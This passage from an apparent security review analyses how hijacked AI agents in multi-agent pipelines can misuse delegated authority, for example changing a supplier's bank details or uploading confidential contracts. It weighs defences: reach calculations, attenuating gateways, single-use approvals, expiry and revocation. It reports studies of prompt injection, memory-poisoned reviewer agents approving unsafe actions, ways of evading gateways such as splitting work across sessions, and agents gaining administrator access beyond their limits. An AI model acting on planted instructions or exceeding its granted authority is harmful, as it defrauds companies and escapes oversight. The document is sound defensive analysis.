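Reviewing each agent separately would miss the problem. Suppose the company forbids any agent that reads outside email from changing bank details. R can't change them itself and P can't read the mailbox, so each complies when reviewed alone, but R can get the details changed through P, which breaks the rule. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a similar argument by Tallam that the spread of authority is a problem of the whole workflow, which access checks at each endpoint can't solve.

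Parisel assumes that agents that communicate can influence each other in both directions, because one sends tasks and the other returns results. On that assumption, W's reach is also five permissions. A malicious web page could influence W's report to R, and R could then instruct P. Removing the link between R and P would reduce the reach of R, D and W to four permissions each and leave P with only its own. Counting both directions seems safer, given how well false error reports worked on orchestrators.

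Parisel accepts that this is a worst case. A link that lets R send only an invoice number, an amount and a date counts the same as one that carries any text, although an attacker can do much less with it.

His method can also understate the risk, because it ignores links between agents whose resources are close together in the company's structure. He defines the distance between two resources as

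F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, and F runs from 1 to 2 depending on how sensitive they are. In his example, the finance division has depth 2, so two resources within it are at most 2 × 2⁻⁵ = 0.0625 apart. The example counts only links that span at least 0.21875, the distance between sensitive resources in finance and engineering. If everything that R and P can use belongs to finance, the calculation would leave out R's link to P, and with it the bank fraud. Parisel lets each company choose the threshold, so a company worried about this kind of fraud should set it much lower or count every link.

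A large company would need software to do the calculation, because four agents have 12 possible one-way links but 50 agents have 2,450. Parisel would repeat the calculation whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change.

### Agents that never enter the inventory

The main objection to posture management is that an agent's configuration doesn't show what has happened. R, D, W and P would have the same owners, tools and permissions the day after the invoice fraud as the day before. A security team could learn from the inventory that R was able to cause the fraud, but not that it had.

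The inventory may also omit the agents involved. Defender stores repeated snapshots of each agent, so a sub-agent that starts and finishes between two snapshots may appear in neither, just as Canale and Soulis' scan missed their five-second agent.

This objection is right about lists of individual agents, but before any sub-agent exists, a company can check which agents may create others, which templates they may use and the most that each template permits. Suppose R may also create agents from a payroll template, H. R's reach then includes the payroll system, even if R has never created such an agent. The company can remove payroll from R's reach by withdrawing R's right to use H, without having to catch a short-lived H agent while it runs.

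Entra works partly in this way. Every agent identity comes from a template called a blueprint, which also holds the credentials the agent uses to get access. Microsoft says that if a developer marks a service as inheritable and an administrator grants the blueprint a permission for it, all current and future agents made from the blueprint receive that permission. A single review of the blueprint can therefore cover agents that haven't been created yet.

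But the reviewer won't find inherited permissions listed on the individual agent in Entra's administration pages or in Microsoft Graph, the interface that other software uses to read the same data. They appear only in the access token that the agent receives when it runs. Semperis, a security vendor, warns that audit tools may miss part of what an agent can do if they don't account for this inheritance. Compass Security (2026), which tested the system, lists four places to check for permission settings, across three kinds of object. It also found no restriction on giving agents powerful roles, such as Owner, in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

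A single review before launch isn't enough either. In one of Microsoft's scenarios, a help desk agent starts with few or no declared permissions. When the company later turns on a feature that creates incident records, an administrator approves the extra permission once and every deployment of the agent inherits it. This is convenient, but one decision after launch can give many agents more access.

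Checking blueprints helps less if sub-agents have no identities of their own. If D, W and P run inside R's process and use R's login, Entra may have no way to distinguish them. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* suggests that the platform should issue each short-lived agent a credential based on what the platform can observe, such as where the agent runs and under which service account, so that nobody has to register the agent in advance. If the agent's framework could instead state an identity in a message, the agent could choose whose permissions it gets.

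A company also needs to know that its limits work. The OpenClaw flaw that let a new session escape the limits on tree depth and number of children would not have shown up in a review of those settings. (Enforcing permissions at the moment of action is a separate control.)

### Evidence of fewer or smaller incidents

Definitions of agent security posture management differ, which partly determines what counts as evidence for it. Patel (2026), in *AI Agent Posture Management*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, defines it to include continuous monitoring, detection of unusual behaviour and ways to stop an agent. Microsoft lists discovery, posture management, detection and runtime protection as separate controls. Both definitions include checking what agents can access, but a claim that posture management detects hijacked agents could be true under Patel's definition and false under Microsoft's.

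Vendors' figures mostly concern how many agents and tools companies don't know about. Canale and Soulis cite one vendor that found MCP servers in 50.8% of nearly 10,000 developer environments. The same vendor says security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's actual AI use. These figures are a good reason to doubt a company's existing inventory of agents and tools, although developer environments are probably not typical of a whole company, and the vendor may benefit from concern about unknown agents and tools.

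Canale and Soulis also cite a 2025 IBM study in which breaches cost organisations with high levels of unapproved AI $670,000 more on average. That doesn't show that an inventory would have saved the money, because organisations with a lot of unapproved AI may have weaker security in general. The figure also doesn't separate agents from chatbots.

Independent measurements are narrower. Dutta and Moharir made records for 13 open-source agents and then changed them in 33 ways, for example by adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their program correctly identified the type of every change. The program is useful for reviewing a new version of an agent, but this test was fairly easy because the program compares two structured files, and one of them already reflects the change. If a developer gives R a new sub-agent and nobody updates the record, the program won't detect the change.

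The researchers also report that their record reveals 100% of the risk categories they modelled, compared with 10.5% for an ordinary software bill of materials. They designed the record to cover these risks, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would work against attacks. The record's risk score may still help a company decide which agents to review first. Seven of the 13 agents combined high autonomy with powerful tools, and a second scoring method ranked the agents in a broadly similar order (correlation 0.73).

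None of these works measures whether posture management leads to fewer or smaller incidents. Parisel's calculation uses an invented company. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* includes a case from a real organisation, but the underlying records are confidential. The field study that Canale and Soulis have proposed would measure how common unapproved agents are and how often their detector raises false alarms, but not harm.

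A company could run a smaller test itself in a copy of its systems. It could send R the same harmless test invoice before and after removing the link to P, and record what R manages to do each time. According to the reach calculation, R should lose access to the accounting system but keep access to the shared drive and the web. If the bank account in the copy still changes after the link is removed, the inventory has missed a route.

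## Can damage be limited when the compromise goes undetected?

If a company removes the link between R and P, a hijacked R can't change a supplier's bank account, but P can't enter invoices for R either. If the company keeps the link, it has to limit what P can do at R's request. Software outside the agents can check each action before it happens, regardless of the models' output. This check doesn't depend on detecting that R is compromised.

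*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) argues that companies should assume some agent will eventually follow planted instructions. It cites a test of 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which 0.5% to 8.5% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). The harm then depends on what the hijacked agent is allowed to do.

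### Narrowing authority at each step

In Muruaga's design, a gateway between the agents and their tools enforces attenuation, so a compromised agent can't pass on more authority than it holds. The gateway calculates a sub-agent's authority as

S(child) = S(parent) ⊓ role(child).

The symbol ⊓ means that the child gets only the resources, actions and types of data that appear in both its parent's authority and its own role. The child is also barred from every combination of actions that either one forbids. As a result, no agent in the chain can gain a permission its parent lacks or drop a prohibition its parent has.

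| In the invoice example | Permitted actions in the accounting system |
|---|---|
| The clerk's task, as passed to R | Enter invoices |
| P's role | Enter invoices, edit supplier records |
| P's authority for this task | Enter invoices |

If R asks P to change a bank account, the gateway refuses, although P could make the change in another task. This requires R to carry the right to enter invoices, even though it has no tool for entering them. If P instead uses its own standing permissions whenever R calls, P's access is not narrowed to the task. The clerk's task also has to be specific, because a task described as "write to the accounting system" would permit the fraud.

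Preventing the theft of the contracts requires another rule, because the task may legitimately require both the shared drive and the web. Muruaga's gateway keeps one history for the whole session, so it can forbid the combination of reading confidential files and sending data outside, even when different agents take the two steps. Under this rule, W can't upload anything once D has read the contracts.

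Muruaga lets the clerk's declared task lift such a ban before the session starts, so the clerk could still send a contract to the company's solicitor. But this rule would not protect that session if R were hijacked.

### Approvals and ceilings

Some actions are too risky to allow without a person's approval. Muruaga ties each approval to one exact action, including its target and details, and lets the agent use the approval only once. If the clerk approves a change to one account number, R can't use that approval for another. In Muruaga's tests, the gateway also rejected expired approvals and approvals from other sessions.

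Requiring approval for an agent's actions helps only if the reviewer checks them properly. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), reviewers should see the proposed effect and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. A clerk who sees a supplier's new account number can phone the supplier to confirm it, but may not do so with fifty requests to approve.

Muruaga also sets ceilings on the depth of the chain, the number of irreversible actions and the computing cost, among other things. A depth limit can greatly reduce the number of agents an attacker controls. In the earlier example, a limit of one generation would reduce the number of descendants from 39 to three. A separate cap on the number of children would prevent R from creating hundreds directly. But neither limit would prevent the bank fraud, which needs only P.

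Limits on actions have to cover the whole tree of agents. Suppose the company allows two bank transfers per task. If each of three sub-agents has its own counter, they can make six transfers in total. Muruaga proves that the resources within an agent's reach can't grow from one step of a chain to the next, but the proof covers a single chain, not the combined effect of several branches.

### Expiry and revocation

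Permissions should also expire, and a sub-agent's permission should expire no later than its parent's. Suppose instead that each agent could give its sub-agent a permission that lasts an hour from when it is issued. R could create a sub-agent just before its own hour ended, and that sub-agent could do the same, so a chain of three agents could stay active for almost three hours.

Revocation, which means cancelling authority early, has to reach every descendant, and this is harder than cancelling R's own access. Suppose the company cancels R's authority at 10:02, but P received a one-hour token at 10:00. If the accounting system accepts that token without checking whether it is still valid, P can keep using it until 11:00. A five-minute token would expire at 10:05 unless someone renewed it.

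The accounting system could instead check with a central service, at every request, that each grant in P's chain is still valid. Cancelling R's grant would then block all further requests from P and any agent P had created. The service needs a record of where each agent's authority came from, so if P logs in with a shared account that isn't tied to R, cancelling R's grant has no effect on P.

OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. A token may still work after the agent has stopped, and an agent may continue work already under way after losing its token. OpenAI therefore advises companies to verify that delegated work has been contained. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, later agents used a signing key that earlier ones had left behind.

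### A reviewer that approves everything

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens when the agent that reviews actions is compromised. Their system had a Supervisor, a Researcher that gathered information, a Validator that approved or rejected each action, and an Executor that carried it out. Only the Researcher and the Validator used a language model, Gemma 4.

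The researchers gave the system 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran each one three times. The tasks involved real changes to a test database of email records. In the protected version, before acting, the Executor required a signed, single-use token valid for one task and checked with a separate policy program whether the action was permitted on that resource.

In the first attack, memory poisoning, a compromised Validator approved everything. The Executor carried out the unsafe action in all 72 unsafe trials without the checks and in none with both checks, although the Validator still approved the action every time. A company that looked only at the outcome would therefore not have known that its Validator was compromised.

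The researchers then gave the attacker the secret key used to sign tokens and tested the two checks separately.

| What the Executor checked | Unsafe actions carried out |
|---|---|
| Nothing | All |
| Signed token only | All |
| Policy only | None |
| Signed token and policy | None |

An attacker with the key can sign a token for any action. The signature shows that someone with the key issued the token, but not that the company permits the action. Tokens may still stop attackers who don't have the key, but Safin and colleagues didn't measure this.

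The researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals without calling a model, so the experiment can't show how often poisoned memory would take over a real reviewer. It is a good test of whether a forged approval then leads to an action.

The policy check result also needs careful interpretation, because the main policy came from the same labels that the researchers used to decide which tasks were unsafe. If the software enforced that policy correctly, there could be no unsafe actions. The researchers also found none when they repeated the test with a handwritten policy that did not use the labels. But the same group wrote the tasks and the handwritten policy, and that policy matched the labels on all 60 tasks. A company's policy is unlikely to be that accurate.

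### When suspicion blocks the work

In the second attack, the Researcher retrieved a document falsely claiming that the action already had approval. This caused no unsafe actions, even without the checks, because the Validator rejected every unsafe task. But the false claim also made the Validator more likely to reject ordinary work. It blocked 64 of 108 safe trials (59%) without the checks and 53 (49%) with them. The checks can only block more actions, so they can't explain the improvement. Safin and colleagues attribute it to variation in the model's judgement.

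An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the company might be satisfied with that result. To reduce the problem, the researchers added an Observer, another call to the same model that removed false approval claims before the Validator read them. Blocked safe trials fell from 53 to eight. The Validator then wrongly approved three of the 72 unsafe trials, but the policy check stopped all three.

The planted claim was easy to spot, so a subtler one might get more unsafe tasks past the Validator and the Observer. Better wording wouldn't help an attacker get past the policy check, because it doesn't read the document. The researchers used one model and one framework, and tested separate checks only once, so others should repeat the study on more varied systems.

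### Results for Bounded Agents

Muruaga tested a broader set of limits on 3,154 cases. Of these, 949 measured how well agents completed their normal tasks, and the rest tested the limits. The main attack tests used three public benchmarks. On AgentDojo, Muruaga simulated a fully compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. On the other two, InjecAgent and ASB, he only checked whether his software would allow the attacker's call, so the success rate without limits was 100% by design.

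| Benchmark and attack | Success without limits | Success with limits |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| ASB, disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |
| ASB, stealthy attacks | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo, sending data out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The limits worked best when an attack needed two actions, such as reading data and sending it out, and worst on direct harm, where one permitted action was enough. The bank fraud can be this kind of direct harm. If the clerk's task allows P to edit supplier records, the gateway allows the change without checking whether the new account number is genuine.

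These benchmarks mainly test one agent with tools, so they provide little evidence about delegation. The evidence for chains comes from 99 scripted scenarios of two to eight steps. The software allowed or refused the action as intended in all 99, but Muruaga wrote both the scenarios and the software. He also compared his limits with Progent, an existing system that controls an agent's tools. Both stopped every attack in that comparison, and Progent completed slightly more of the normal work. A company using a single agent may therefore not need Muruaga's more elaborate design.

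### What the limits cost

The checks added little delay, with 99% taking no more than 0.24 milliseconds on an idle laptop. This excludes the time to send a request to a gateway on another computer, which could easily be longer than the check.

The loss of useful work was larger. Muruaga measured it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in four settings. In the strict version, the gateway refused every action that needed approval. In the interactive version, the test simulated a person granting those approvals.

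| Setting | Tasks completed without limits | Strict limits | Interactive limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Agents completed about 84% of tasks without limits. Across all 949 cases, completion fell by 13.9 percentage points under strict limits, or roughly one in six of the tasks completed without limits, and by 8.6 points under interactive limits, or roughly one in ten. Banking, the setting closest to the invoice example, had the largest loss under strict limits.

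The interactive figure doesn't include the time people would spend on approvals. Muruaga also corrected faulty policies before the final runs, so a company's first attempt might block more legitimate work. A company might accept the approval time and blocked work for payments but not for summarising meetings.

### Harm that still gets through

Some harmful actions are within the agent's authority. On AgentDojo, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded despite the limits, and 14 of those 18 used the same type of action as the user's task. For example, an agent that may update scheduled payments can update one in the attacker's favour. The company could also check the details of each action, such as whether an account number matches one the supplier has confirmed by phone. Muruaga leaves such checks to other software.

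Policies can also be wrong. Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions can cause a prohibited outcome if the list of forbidden combinations covers every such outcome. Almost all the difficulty is in writing that list. When he removed one pair of actions from the list for InjecAgent, the success rate for stealing data rose from 0% to 39.9%. On ASB, two kinds of data-exporting tools got through because the software had classed them as writing data instead of sending it out.

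An attacker may also avoid the check. Muruaga's history covers only one session, so D could copy the contracts into a shared file in one session and W could upload them in another. His software allowed this kind of split in testing, and he lists it as a limitation. A command line may also offer a way around the gateway, as with the capability registry proposed for OpenClaw.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes how an agent without a command line may still get another program to run an attacker's code by writing to certain configuration files. NVIDIA therefore recommends that the operating system allow agents to write only to a folder whose files can't run as programs.

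### OpenAI and NVIDIA's red team

OpenAI and NVIDIA both advise companies to put firm limits outside the model, but they differ in emphasis. OpenAI starts with the user's task. Its guide describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to expire and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be permitted, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to the task and requiring separate approval for the new commitment.

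NVIDIA's advice comes from its red team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses. Over six months, the team repeatedly found agents that too many people could use, tools that could run any code, unrestricted network connections and exposed passwords or keys. The team doesn't report its success rates or how many agents it tested, so the findings don't show how common these faults are.

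When an agent's network connections were restricted, the red team had to work through the agent itself, which was slower and less reliable. But the team could still persuade agents to reveal secrets in the chat window. NVIDIA concludes that secrets should stay out of the agent's reach, and that a task should get a short-lived token that the company revokes when the task ends.

The two companies disagree somewhat about using models as guards. NVIDIA says its team routinely defeated such guards, and recommends fixed rules as the first line of defence. OpenAI sees a role for "guardian agents" that assess requests for access, but says these advisory checks should never be the only protection against an unacceptable action. Safin and colleagues' results support using a model guard followed by fixed rules, since the Observer rescued legitimate work and the policy check stopped the remaining errors.

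NVIDIA also recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the user who calls it, while keeping them as few as possible. Matching the user's permissions isn't enough, because in the ServiceNow test the agents had exactly the permissions of the administrator who called them, and the attacker misused those. OpenAI's task limit is better here, because categorising a ticket doesn't require permission to change another record. OpenAI and NVIDIA both sell products for running agents, but companies can apply most of this advice with other suppliers' tools.

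### Government guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the joint guidance that CISA and five other agencies published in May, supports the same approach. The agencies say operators can't always see when agents create sub-agents or extend a delegation chain. They recommend checking identity and authority centrally for each request. They also say agents shouldn't delegate without approval unless the grant has an expiry time and a recorded chain.

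The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents. This gives weaker protection if the agents share a model and have read the same planted text, because one attack could work on all of them.

The agencies go further than OpenAI or NVIDIA by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice probably wouldn't let P change bank details at all. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations that an agent they can't "understand, monitor or contain" isn't ready to deploy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

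*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises interim advice that the NCSC published in August after several incidents involving AI models. The advice warns against relying only on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. It recommends sandboxes, network connections blocked by default, and a way to halt agents immediately. The NCSC also warns that agents may find weaknesses in these controls, as OpenAI's agents did when they gained administrator access to Artifactory. The NCSC is still developing formal guidance.

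In October, NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with rogue agents, according to Townsend (*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, 2026).

### What detection is still needed for

Limits can contain a compromised agent, but the agent stays compromised. Safin and colleagues' Validator would have kept approving unsafe actions until someone noticed. An attacker could also keep trying different requests until the policy wrongly allowed one. If 3% of requests got through, roughly the share of AgentDojo attacks that got past Muruaga's limits, 50 independent attempts would have about a 78% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and an attacker who can learn from refusals might do better than this estimate.

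Refusals can also reveal the attacker, so a company that ignores them loses some of the best evidence its limits produce. If P's task is to enter invoices, a blocked attempt to change a bank account is a much clearer warning than another connection to the accounting system. Not every refusal indicates an attack, though, since Muruaga's limits also blocked legitimate work.

The company also needs detection to start revocation, find harmful actions that the policy allowed and identify the memory or files that need cleaning. Detection doesn't always have to be immediate. If the company waits three days before paying a supplier whose bank account has changed, an alert on the second day can still prevent the loss. A waiting period can't protect the contracts, so the gateway has to block that upload.
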